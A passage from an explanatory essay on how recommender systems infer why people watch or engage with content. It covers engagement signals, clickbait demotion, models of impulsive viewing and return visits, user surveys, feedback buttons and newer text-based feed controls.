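People looked about 4 percent longer at a post that was one standard deviation more sensational, but the odds that they would like or share it were about 20 percent lower. When a post was one standard deviation more credible, they looked at it for slightly less time, but the odds of a like or share were 24 percent higher. So people can look longer at posts they are less willing to share. The link to curiosity is tentative, because a post can be sensational without raising a question, and pressing the like or share button did not change what anyone else saw.

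### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule shows how a site could combine several weak signals. All the numbers in this example are invented. A viewer finishes a video, then doesn't save it, share it or come back to the subject:

| | Wanting | Curiosity | Vigilance | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of finishing the video | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
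| Probability once she finishes | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Chance of no save, share or return | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability after both signals | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For wanting, the first step multiplies 0.4 by 0.8 to get 0.32. The products for all four motives add up to 0.72, and 0.32 ÷ 0.72 is 0.44. The second step multiplies 0.32 by 0.2 to get 0.064. The new total is 0.304, and 0.064 ÷ 0.304 is 0.21.

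Finishing the video hardly changes the probabilities, because it is fairly likely under every motive. Her behavior afterwards changes them much more. Someone who wanted the video would say nothing and not return only a fifth of the time, compared with four-fifths for someone who was curious.

If she had saved the video, shared it or come back, the estimate for wanting would have risen to 0.62 and the estimate for vigilance only to 0.24. So a worried sister who kept returning would probably be recorded as someone who liked the videos. In this example, people who want a video and people who are worried by it behave too similarly afterwards for the signal to separate them well.

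The calculation assumes that the signals are independent once the motive is known. Among curious viewers, for example, those who finish a video would be as likely to save it as those who don't. This is probably false for real viewers. Someone in a hurry may neither finish nor save a video, whatever her motive, and someone without an account can't save anything.

Adding more signals can make this error worse. Suppose the site also notices that she didn't press "like", and assigns that the same four chances as the missing save, share or return. Curiosity rises to 0.76 and wanting falls to 0.07. But if she never presses buttons, the missing like adds no information beyond the missing save.

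The starting probabilities matter too. For a video about a flood, a site might reasonably start with 0.2 for wanting, 0.2 for curiosity, 0.5 for vigilance and 0.1 for opposition. The original two signals would then leave curiosity at 0.40 and vigilance at 0.38, which is too close to act on.

### Facebook's remedies for clickbait

Facebook compared signals when it tried to demote clickbait, meaning links whose headlines withhold the key fact so that people will click. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explains that these links rose in the feed because they received many clicks. Yet in a survey, people said 80 percent of the time that they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

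Facebook began to look at how long people spent reading after they clicked a link. If they came straight back, it inferred that they hadn't found what they wanted. According to Entrepreneur's *Facebook Clamps Down on ‘Clickbait’*, it also counted it against a link if many people clicked but few liked or commented.

Facebook kept adjusting these measures. In April 2016, according to Fortune (2016), it announced that it would also estimate how long people spent reading articles in its app, excluding loading time, which could have made a slow page look absorbing. That August it announced another change to reduce clickbait, which Fortune (2016) called very similar to its 2014 change, so the earlier remedies had evidently not ended the problem.

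Reading time can't distinguish a curious reader who got her answer from one who found there wasn't any. Digiday objected in 2014 that measuring reading time might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. A reader who wants to know who won an election can find out in five seconds and go back to Facebook satisfied, but a reader tricked by the headline may also go back after five seconds.

Likes and comments have different weaknesses. Few people press "like" on a report about a fatal fire, even if they are glad to have read it, so a system that relies on likes could demote news that worried readers need. A system that relies on comments would not demote an article that provokes 500 furious objections.

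Facebook's task was easier than inferring one person's motive because it was judging links and could average over everyone who clicked. If thousands of readers with different motives click a link and nearly all return within seconds without commenting, a misleading headline is a likely explanation. One reader's quick return would be very weak evidence of that.

### Hesitation and tolerance

Zou and colleagues applied a similar idea to individual viewers. They define hesitation as being unsure whether something is interesting and putting in extra effort to decide, and tolerance as continuing with something after realizing it isn't wanted. An ordinary log records both as a click.

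In surveys by Zou and colleagues, 94 percent of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59 percent said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted when they explored something at length and then lost interest. Seventy percent said they would eventually stop using a platform if this kept happening. People often don't follow through on such statements, so the researchers also examined records from the shopping site Taobao and the short-video app Kuaishou.

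Taobao shoppers who made more clicks that led to neither a purchase nor a saved item, and Kuaishou viewers who watched smaller shares of their videos, were more likely to become less active the following week. Tolerating content they didn't want may have driven them away, but they may also have already been losing interest in the app and so clicked carelessly.

An experiment on a Chinese video platform provides better evidence. The platform had been training its recommender to treat every click as a success. Zou and colleagues changed this for clicks where the user watched a smaller percentage of the video than her average. These clicks counted as failures in two experimental groups and as weak successes in two others, with less weight the further the viewing fell below her average. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days.

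| How short viewings counted | Change in next-day return rate | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As failures, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak successes, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak successes, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results varied widely. In group 3, the daily change in the return rate ranged from −1.82 percent to +2.70 percent, so the average of +0.15 percent is weak evidence by itself. The rate rose on 21 of the 28 days, which is stronger evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely and the days were independent, at least 21 rises would occur less than 1 percent of the time, but results from the same users on successive days aren't fully independent.

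People in three of the four groups spent less time on the platform but were more likely to return the next day. Zou and colleagues suggest that people hadn't valued the lost minutes. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask these users whether they were more satisfied, and a week is too short to show a lasting effect.

Their definition of a short viewing also covers many viewings that satisfied the viewer. Anyone whose viewing time varies watches some videos for less than her own average, including ones she is glad to have seen. A curious viewer may leave halfway because she has her answer. The woman preparing a rebuttal may play a speech at double speed and skip to the passage she needs, and the worried sister may stop because she can't bear any more. The recommender would count all three viewings as evidence that the video was a poor choice, although the sister may need to come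 back to it tomorrow.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

The fall in viewing time would be puzzling if people always watched as much as they wanted to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically model people who don't always do so. They assume the site aims only to please its users, to show that it can fail to do so even without a conflict over profit.

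The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 considers the future, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- **p, or moreishness**, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
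- **q, or span**, is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has any interest in more.
- **v, or average value**, is what an item is worth to system 2 while that interest lasts.
- **W, or the outside option**, is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session starts with items the user wants. There are 1 ÷ (1 − q) of them on average, and each leaves her better off by v − W. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may keep her there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives:

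average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average utility = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.8, each item is worth 2 points and the outside option is worth 1. The user wants five items on average. The table shows what happens as the site chooses more moreish content:

| p | Items she wants | Items she doesn't want | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
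| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from six items to nine and cuts utility from 4 points to 1. The site could also reach nine items by keeping p at 0.5 and raising q to 0.875, for example by finding videos on a subject that interests the user for longer. She would then want eight of the nine, and her utility would be 7. A designer who compared only session lengths would see the same improvement in both cases.

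System 2 also decides whether the user visits at all, based on a rough sense of how visits tend to turn out. Once p rises above 0.833, a visit would on average leave her worse off, so she stays away. As p rises, the designer would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that when a site can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

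Sessions can also grow longer while benefiting the user less, even when she has no trouble stopping (p = 0). If videos are worth 5 points each and q is 0.5, she watches two on average and gains 8 points. If they are worth 2 points each and q is 0.8, she watches five on average and gains 5 points. This could easily happen to a curious viewer if a site replaced one clear explanation with a series that spread the same facts over several episodes.

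If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, choosing the content that people watch longest comes close to giving them the most utility. But the site doesn't observe p, q or v, so it can't tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose several ways to tell whether people stay on a site out of impulse. A site can ask people how much time they meant to spend and compare it with how much they did spend. It can count visitors as well as minutes, because longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest high moreishness, the impulsive pull to keep going. It can also suggest a break, which gives system 2, the deliberate part of the mind, a chance to act. If many people leave at the break, they were probably continuing on impulse. Automatic play should have the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip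 much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

A break could help the woman who is drawn to the group and wishes she weren't, and it might help the worried sister at three in the morning. But when a person is watching deliberately, a break wouldn't separate curiosity, vigilance and opposition from liking, because any of the four would make her continue afterward. In the model, a film the sister dreads could have a high v because finding out about her brother is worth so much to her.

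### Inferring value from return visits

Deciding to open an app is often more deliberate than deciding to keep scrolling. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (*System-2 Recommenders*, 2024) therefore propose using the timing of return visits to infer what people value. They assume that an impulsive session makes another visit more likely for a short time, and that a useful session does so for longer.

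Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use models of this kind for earthquakes. Here the events are visits, and t is the time since an earlier visit:

visit rate = base rate + the sum, over all earlier visits, of a₁β₁exp(−β₁t) + a₂β₂exp(−β₂t)

The a₁ term is the effect of moreishness, and the a₂ term is the effect of utility. Each a is the average number of extra visits that a session prompts directly through that effect, and each β sets how quickly the effect fades. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂.

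Agarwal and colleagues mostly set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1 in their simulations. Suppose time is in days and both values of a are 0.25, so that each effect prompts one extra visit for every four sessions. Immediately after a session, moreishness adds 1 to the daily visit rate and utility adds 0.25. A day later, moreishness adds only 0.02, but utility adds 0.09. The two effects bring the user back equally often, so only the timing of her visits can distinguish them.

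The recommender gives each video a list of numbers describing its features, and gives the user two matching lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. It looks for the user lists that make her recorded visit times most likely, then ranks videos by the useful list alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both lists can be identified from enough data if the two effects fade at different speeds and the user sees varied enough videos. They also assume that what the site shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before, which is probably false for a recommender that reacts to each visit.

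In tests on simulated users, the method estimated what a user found moreish and useful very poorly when the two effects faded at the same speed, but its estimates improved sharply as the speeds diverged. Ranking by estimated utility gave the user the highest score possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of utility and moreishness almost halved that score, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

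The method fitted the same model that had generated the simulated visits, so these results show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes. The method also needed a lot of data. The test of fading speeds used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions for one simulated user, and a real person visiting ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining the records of similar users, but if the site defined similarity by what people watched, this would put the worried sister together with the group's admirers.

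Worry also brings people back, often for a long time. The sister may return every evening for months, and the model would count this lasting effect as utility. That is partly right, since she approves of her visits. But the recommender would also attribute her return to the films she watched, when she actually came back because her brother was still in the group. If she had watched recruitment films on most evenings, it would recommend more of them and might never try the advice for families that would help her more.

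The model could represent some outside influences by letting the base rate change over time. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for seasonal patterns, which affect many users at once and which a site can learn. It would be much harder for the evening when the brother missed a phone call. Agarwal and colleagues also say they don't model long-term addictive behavior, in which visits may have little to do with how good the previous ones were. Compulsive checking is likely to cause the same difficulty.

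Curiosity can lead to the opposite mistake. A clear explanation of the group may end the newspaper reader's interest in it, while a bad one may bring her back the next day to look for a better one. A site that judged both by her return visits could rate the bad explanation as more useful. This is less of a problem if a good answer makes her trust the site and return with other questions, so a designer should look at visits to the whole site as well as to one subject.

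A drop in visits doesn't always mean lower value either. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents another model of return visits, in which people visit more often if they get enough from each visit and less often if they don't, and adds a hidden level of interest that declines during extended use. In this model, someone can tire of videos she likes, and a rest may do more to bring her back than a better recommendation.

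### Anchoring value to one clear signal

The invented example of the four motives used likelihoods that logs don't contain, so a real system has to estimate them. One way is to find a single behavior whose meaning is fairly certain and use it to interpret the others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) does this with notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. It models value as a latent variable, one that affects behavior but isn't directly observed, and assumes that a user either values a notification or doesn't.

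The "See less often" button serves as the fixed point, or anchor, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of people who don't value a notification press the button. If 30 out of 1,000 people who clicked on a notification pressed it, then about 300 of them didn't value the notification and about 700 did. The site can repeat the calculation for people who replied, shared or watched a video.

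The calculation goes wrong if clicking makes people more likely to press the button. Many people open a notification to find out what it is and only then decide they don't want more like it. If 20 percent of the disappointed clickers press the button, the same 30 presses imply only 150 disappointed people, and the estimated share who valued the notification rises to 85 percent.

Milli and colleagues fitted three versions of their model to three days of data from millions of users. The simplest assumed that all behaviors were independent once value was known, as in the example of the four motives. Another version recognized that some actions require others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. The full version also allowed for people opening a notification before pressing "See less often". The table shows some of the estimated probabilities that a user valued a notification, given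 one thing she did:

| Behavior | Independent behaviors | With required steps | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked it | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Looked for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoted it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The independence assumption produced impossible negative numbers, such as −1.19 for a click, which appear as zeros in its column. Even the version with required steps implied that most behaviors, including clicks, made value less likely than the 50 percent the model started from. The results became plausible only when the model allowed for people gathering information before they judged.

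Unlike a fixed weight for time spent, the full model can also learn that the same behavior means different things in different situations. When someone opened a notification from her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued the notification was 0.91. When she clicked on it from inside the app and stayed a long time, the probability was only 0.64, presumably because she was already there for other reasons.

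These probabilities depend on several guesses. Milli and colleagues estimated how clicking and opening relate to value by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, and they call this a rough method that needs care. They also judged the three versions partly by whether the results matched their expectations, including the expectation that nearly every behavior should be a sign of value. The high figure for replies is therefore weak evidence that people who reply are pleased.

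The paper warns that people may reply in anger or click to learn more, but its anchor can't identify either motive. The woman with the rebuttal has no more reason to press "See less often" than to press "not interested" on X. The model gives a probability of 1 that she values each post she quotes, which is a reasonable estimate of whether she wants more such posts, but not of whether she agrees with the group.

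The choice of anchor therefore determines what "value" means. A positive signal would not necessarily be safer. Milli and colleagues point out that people on Twitter also pressed "like" to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, and they recommend studying why users press a button before relying on it as an anchor.

An anchor for vigilance would have to be an action that worried people take and others rarely do, such as opening a page of advice for relatives of members. The site could then look for other behavior that often accompanies it. But journalists and students read such pages too, so the model would need a rough estimate of the share of readers who were worried, and the log doesn't record who was.

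## Asking people and letting them correct the inference

A site that wants to know how many readers of an advice page are worried could ask some of them. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued that recommender systems do too little of this. They use "behaviorism" to mean building and judging these systems mostly by what users do, and they urge designers to listen as well to what users say about the items they like, the control they want and how they perceive the system. One reason is that some people want help to change. The past behavior of a woman who wants to get fitter shows the choices she hopes to stop making. If the goal comes from her, a designer who helps her also has a good answer to the charge of paternalism.

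Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani made a similar case in a 2022 article. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarizes their view that we can't learn what people want or what is best for them by watching their choices. What I Learn's *Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes their proposal to ask people, and to use "models that separate motives, behaviors, and outcomes". For the worried sister, the motive is fear for her brother, the behavior is finishing six videos, and the outcome may be a better conversation with him, but a viewing log contains only the videos.

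### What each question measures

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence and the experience of staff from seven large platforms. Most of those platforms already survey users about single items, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time or whether they want to see more like it. The four women who might have watched the six videos would probably answer such questions like this:

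| Question | Drawn to the group | Curious | Worried about her brother | Preparing a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want more like this? | Yes, or wishes she didn't | No, once she has her answer | No, but wants help for families | Yes |
| Was this worth your time? | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you agree with it? | Partly | Has no settled view | No | No |
| Do you want to hear if something changes? | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes, at once | Yes |

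Asking "Was this worth your time?" hardly separates curiosity, vigilance and endorsement. Platforms have also found that people say yes to the question too readily for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey had a single unfavorable option, "not good", and four favorable ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". Such a scale measures how much someone valued a video but not why.

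Asking whether she agrees with the post distinguishes the woman with the rebuttal from an admirer, and asking whether she wants more posts like this distinguishes her from the curious reader. Even with both answers, the inference can be wrong, because "like this" can refer to almost anything about a post. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or her dress.

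A site could also ask the worried sister why she watched, and offer answers such as "I enjoy this", "I wanted to find something out", "I'm worried" and "I disagree with it". She should be able to choose more than one. However, she might not be willing to tell a video company that she fears for her brother.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Several platforms found that users answered very differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it might anger others. Asking whether they liked a post also got different results from asking whether it was good for the world. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision to demote something. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other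 measures of misinformation. If so, the company didn't choose the question to find out what each user wanted, though the answers may still have been useful.

### When answers and quick reactions disagree

The best-known evidence that people's answers differ from their quick reactions comes from the audit of Facebook's feed in the United States and India in *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). In the US part, 662 users shared their screens on a video call. For each post by a person among the first 60 in their feed, they rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Interviewers noted the poster's apparent race without telling users that the study was about race.

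Users gave very similar ratings to posts by friends of their own race and of other races, but Facebook ranked own-race posts 1.19 places higher on average than other posts users wanted equally. In the US, this gap was enough for the least wanted quarter of own-race posts to rank about as high as the next quarter up of posts by other friends. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the gap was 1.11 places.

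For 104 of the US users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on:

| Set of posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| The ten they most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ten they responded to | 59.9% |

Part of the last figure may reflect what Facebook chose to show them. Still, a system that learned only from their responses would infer a preference for their own group that they didn't express when asked.

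The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, Facebook's feature for suggesting new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to responding to a post. This fits the explanation that Facebook's feed learned from automatic behavior, but users answered different questions in the two parts of the audit. They rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was.

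That difference also weakens one of the researchers' replies to the worry that people answered in ways that made them look good. They argue that such answers would have affected both parts of the audit, but people have less reason to exaggerate how well they know somebody. The researchers' other reply is stronger. When they asked 50 participants what the study was about, nobody mentioned race. But participants rated their friends' posts in front of an interviewer, and they may have tried to seem fair without guessing the study's purpose.

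Agan and colleagues tested the effect of haste in an experiment with 981 people. Each participant chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films could not explain a preference for one group's recommendations. Some participants had 5 minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty.

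In the first experiment, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unrushed participants. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.5 points for the rushed and 0.8 for the unrushed, and neither was statistically significant. So the evidence that haste makes people's own choices more biased comes only from the first experiment.

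The researchers also trained recommenders on the choices. In the first experiment, the one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about 1 place for the one trained on unrushed choices. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unrushed ones, although the participants had shown no clear bias. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages out much of the unpredictable variation in people's choices, so a slight but consistent bias can greatly affect the ranking. Haste less clearly explains the difference in the second experiment, because the rushed men's own choices were, if anything, less biased.

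Agan (2025) registered a plan, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, to repeat the experiment with 1,600 white men. The design could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points or more between rushed and unrushed participants. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger study might miss an effect of that size.

### What platforms have learned from other signals

Platforms have good reasons for relying on engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe 2020 experiments that gave some Facebook and Instagram users mostly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, these users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Several platforms also found that users with chronological feeds were less likely to keep coming back. People are free to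 leave, so ranking by engagement must capture much of what they want.

Adding other signals can work better still, though the benefit may take months to appear. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, chiefly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertising, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Companies often decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. Looking only at engagement in such a test would probably have led them to the wrong conclusion in both cases. Similarly, in the Chinese video platform's experiment with short viewings, viewing time mostly fell but return visits rose.

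Surveys have helped with particular problems. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another test, it used clicks on the X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 percent, and inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10 percent less common. These results describe whole populations of users and don't show that Facebook understood why any one person disliked a post.

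The evidence on whether surveys keep people coming back is less clear. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term use, but other models were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Questions about a user's life as a whole are even less useful for choosing between rankings, because most changes to a feed move measures such as well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change in 2018 and found no difference in their well-being after six months. Feeds could still have such effects, because experiments on individual users don't measure how a ranking changes what everyone else posts.

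### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

Few users see a survey, so platforms use the answers they get to guess the missing ones. A platform picks viewings at random and asks those viewers a question. It trains a model to predict each answer from data about the video, the viewer and her behavior. It then applies the model to every video it might recommend and adds the predicted answer to the video's ranking score.

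One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Suppose half of all viewers would say yes to a question, and the site sorts them into two equal groups by its predictions. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 percent of the group with the higher predictions would say yes, compared with 40 percent of the other group. Such predictions can improve millions of recommendations on average, but they are a poor guide to any one viewer's answer. They may be better for videos of cats than for politics, so a site may need to ask more often about some subjects.

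Agan and colleagues propose using survey answers to correct the behavior-based score instead of replacing it. The site compares what people do with what they say for each kind of viewer and video, predicts the gap, and adjusts the score by that amount. Suppose women who have watched six videos about the group get a score of 90 out of 100 for the next one. The site surveys 100 of them, and 40 say they want more. If a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0, their average answer is 40, so the site subtracts 50 points from the score.

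The correction is right on average, but the site applies it to all 100 women, so those who want more videos will see fewer and those who don't will still see some. The site can treat them differently only if its records contain something that distinguishes them, such as a visit to a page of advice for relatives. It is therefore easier to learn from a survey how common each motive is than to learn which women have it.

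Even the average may be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch one of the group's films, and 700 of them want more. If 10 percent of those 700 answer the survey but only 2 percent of the other 300 do, the site receives 70 yeses and 6 noes. About 92 percent of the replies are yeses, though only 70 percent of viewers want more. Surveying a million people would give the same result if the response rates stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues consider it an advantage that platforms usually show surveys to a random sample, but the people who reply may not be a random sample.

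A site can give more weight to survey answers from groups that rarely respond, such as teenagers. This works if the teenagers who respond are like those who don't. It fails if worried viewers of every age close the survey because they want to find out what happened. The site could check by offering to pay a random sample of viewers who didn't respond to answer the survey, though a few would still refuse.

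People may also give answers that make them look good. Someone who says he wants documentaries but watches only crime shows may be doing this, or he may sincerely wish he watched something else. If he is sincere, his answer is a better guide to what he endorses than his viewing is. A designer could let him privately set up next week's home page, where he would have little reason to choose documentaries just to look good. Asking him what would make other people angry also makes an honest answer less embarrassing, but it measures what he believes about others.

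Asking about a preference can also create it. A woman who has seen the group's name in the news but never thought about it might become uneasy if the site asks, "Are you worried about this group?" She would then be telling the truth if she said yes, but only because the question had worried her. To detect this, a site could ask half of a random sample and then compare what both halves watch or say a month later.

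Prompting people to think can be useful. In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that algorithms could serve as "thought partners" that help people work out what they would choose on their most considered judgment, given all the available information. This is close to what Frankfurt and Watson meant by reflection. But it also makes the wording of the questions matter more, because whoever writes them influences the judgment people reach.

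### Feedback buttons

Users can answer a survey only when the site offers one, but they can use a control such as "not interested" to correct the site whenever they like. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users adjust what they see. Little can be inferred from this about what users want, as an internal Meta document from 2021 shows. When Meta showed like counts by default, 0.72 percent of users hid them, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden. The share who would prefer not to see them could be anywhere between those figures.

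People who do press the buttons may find that little happens. Ricks and McCrosky's (2022) study for the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?*, tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. It randomly assigned people to groups in which the button sent YouTube one of four messages or, as a placebo, did nothing (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*). Over nearly seven months, 6,147 people used the button to reject 30,314 videos.

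Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations and judged 44,434 pairs. They called a recommendation bad if it was similar to a video the person had rejected. Mozilla reports how many bad recommendations each message prevented, compared with the placebo:

| Message to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Remaining for every 100 with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
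| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

YouTube objected to the test. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because this could create echo chambers. The company also said, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that the report didn't account for how its systems work. The objection is partly reasonable, since a person who rejects one video about broken bones hasn't necessarily rejected all of them. Mozilla itself accepts that one press of a button may not justify removing a whole topic, and that what people watch afterwards may give YouTube a reason to bring it back.

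The random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons convincing. The differences make sense because "Don't recommend channel" identifies a source, so YouTube can act on it without guessing, while "Not interested" could mean that the user dislikes the subject, the speaker or the length, or is being shown the same video for the third time. The channel button also suits the worried sister better, because she objects to the group's films, not to discussion of the group. But she would have to block every channel that carries the films, and Gizmodo reports that YouTube often replaced a blocked channel's videos with very similar ones from similar channels.

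### Topic lists and written requests

Since late 2025, platforms have offered controls that let people be more specific about what they want to see. In December 2025, Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", an AI-written list of a user's inferred interests. Users can remove topics, add others and type in what they want more or less of. The feature began with short videos and covered the whole app by June 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reports that the company was also testing easier ways to reach the list, such as dragging down the home screen. Easier access might increase use, which was low for earlier controls.

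The list lets people see an inference and reject it, which a "not interested" button doesn't. But it shows only topics, not people's reasons for looking at them. If the sister found the group's name among her interests, she could leave it there or remove it, but she couldn't use the list to tell Instagram that she was frightened. If she removed the name, she might also stop seeing the reports she needs.

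Other services accept requests in ordinary language. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The feed then changes for three days. A temporary change suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series until she has caught up, but the feature is a poor fit for the sister because the post has to be public.

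YouTube began testing custom feeds in November 2025. A user describes what she wants to watch, and the videos appear in a separate feed at the top of the home page. According to Social Media Today, users can now keep up to eight of these feeds, and unused ones expire after a few weeks. PPC Land's *youtube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that the feature requires watch and search history, so it interprets each request using past behavior.

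Both companies also learn from what people do with the results. YouTube says videos watched in a custom feed join the ordinary watch history and may influence the main home page. The head of Threads, quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, said that engaging with many of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. The system can therefore treat a request meant to last a few days as a lasting interest. If the sister used a custom feed to learn about the group for one evening, the system could repeat the mistake it made with the first six videos.

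There is little evidence yet of how well these controls work. Instagram's announcements describe its control but give no measurements. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2025) reports that recommendations changed surprisingly quickly after its reporter added snowboarding, although Instagram also labeled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's trial can't show how often the system misreads a request or how long the effect lasts. Mozilla's method would suit these controls too. A platform could carry out a randomly chosen set of requests at once and the rest a week later, then compare what the two groups of users saw and how satisfied they were.

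Cunningham and colleagues report that some experts expected language models to make controls more popular, because people's needs are too varied for a fixed set of buttons. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would write a sentence. For people who would rather not be profiled at all, turning recommendations off is simpler. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that Instagram introduced this option in December 2026 as the first part of a settlement over social media harms. Opting out stops the system from acting on a wrong inference, but a worried user also loses any help the system might have found for her.

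### "Keep me informed, but show me less"

The sister's request is common. Many people want to keep up with important news about a war, an epidemic or a court case without seeing posts about it every time they open an app.

A control that only offers "less" can leave people with the posts they least want. Suppose a site shows posts that score above 5.5 for predicted engagement. One of the group's recruitment films scores 10, gossip about a former member scores 8, and a police warning scores 5, so the sister sees the film and the gossip. If she asks for less and the site cuts every score on the subject by 40 percent, the scores fall to 6, 4.8 and 3. She then sees only the film, which is the post she least wanted.

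To do what she asked, the site would need to decide separately how many posts about the group to show her and which ones. It might allow one a week, chosen by whether people similar to her find such posts informative, with an exception for urgent news. The site would need surveys to find that out, because ranking by engagement would select the film again.

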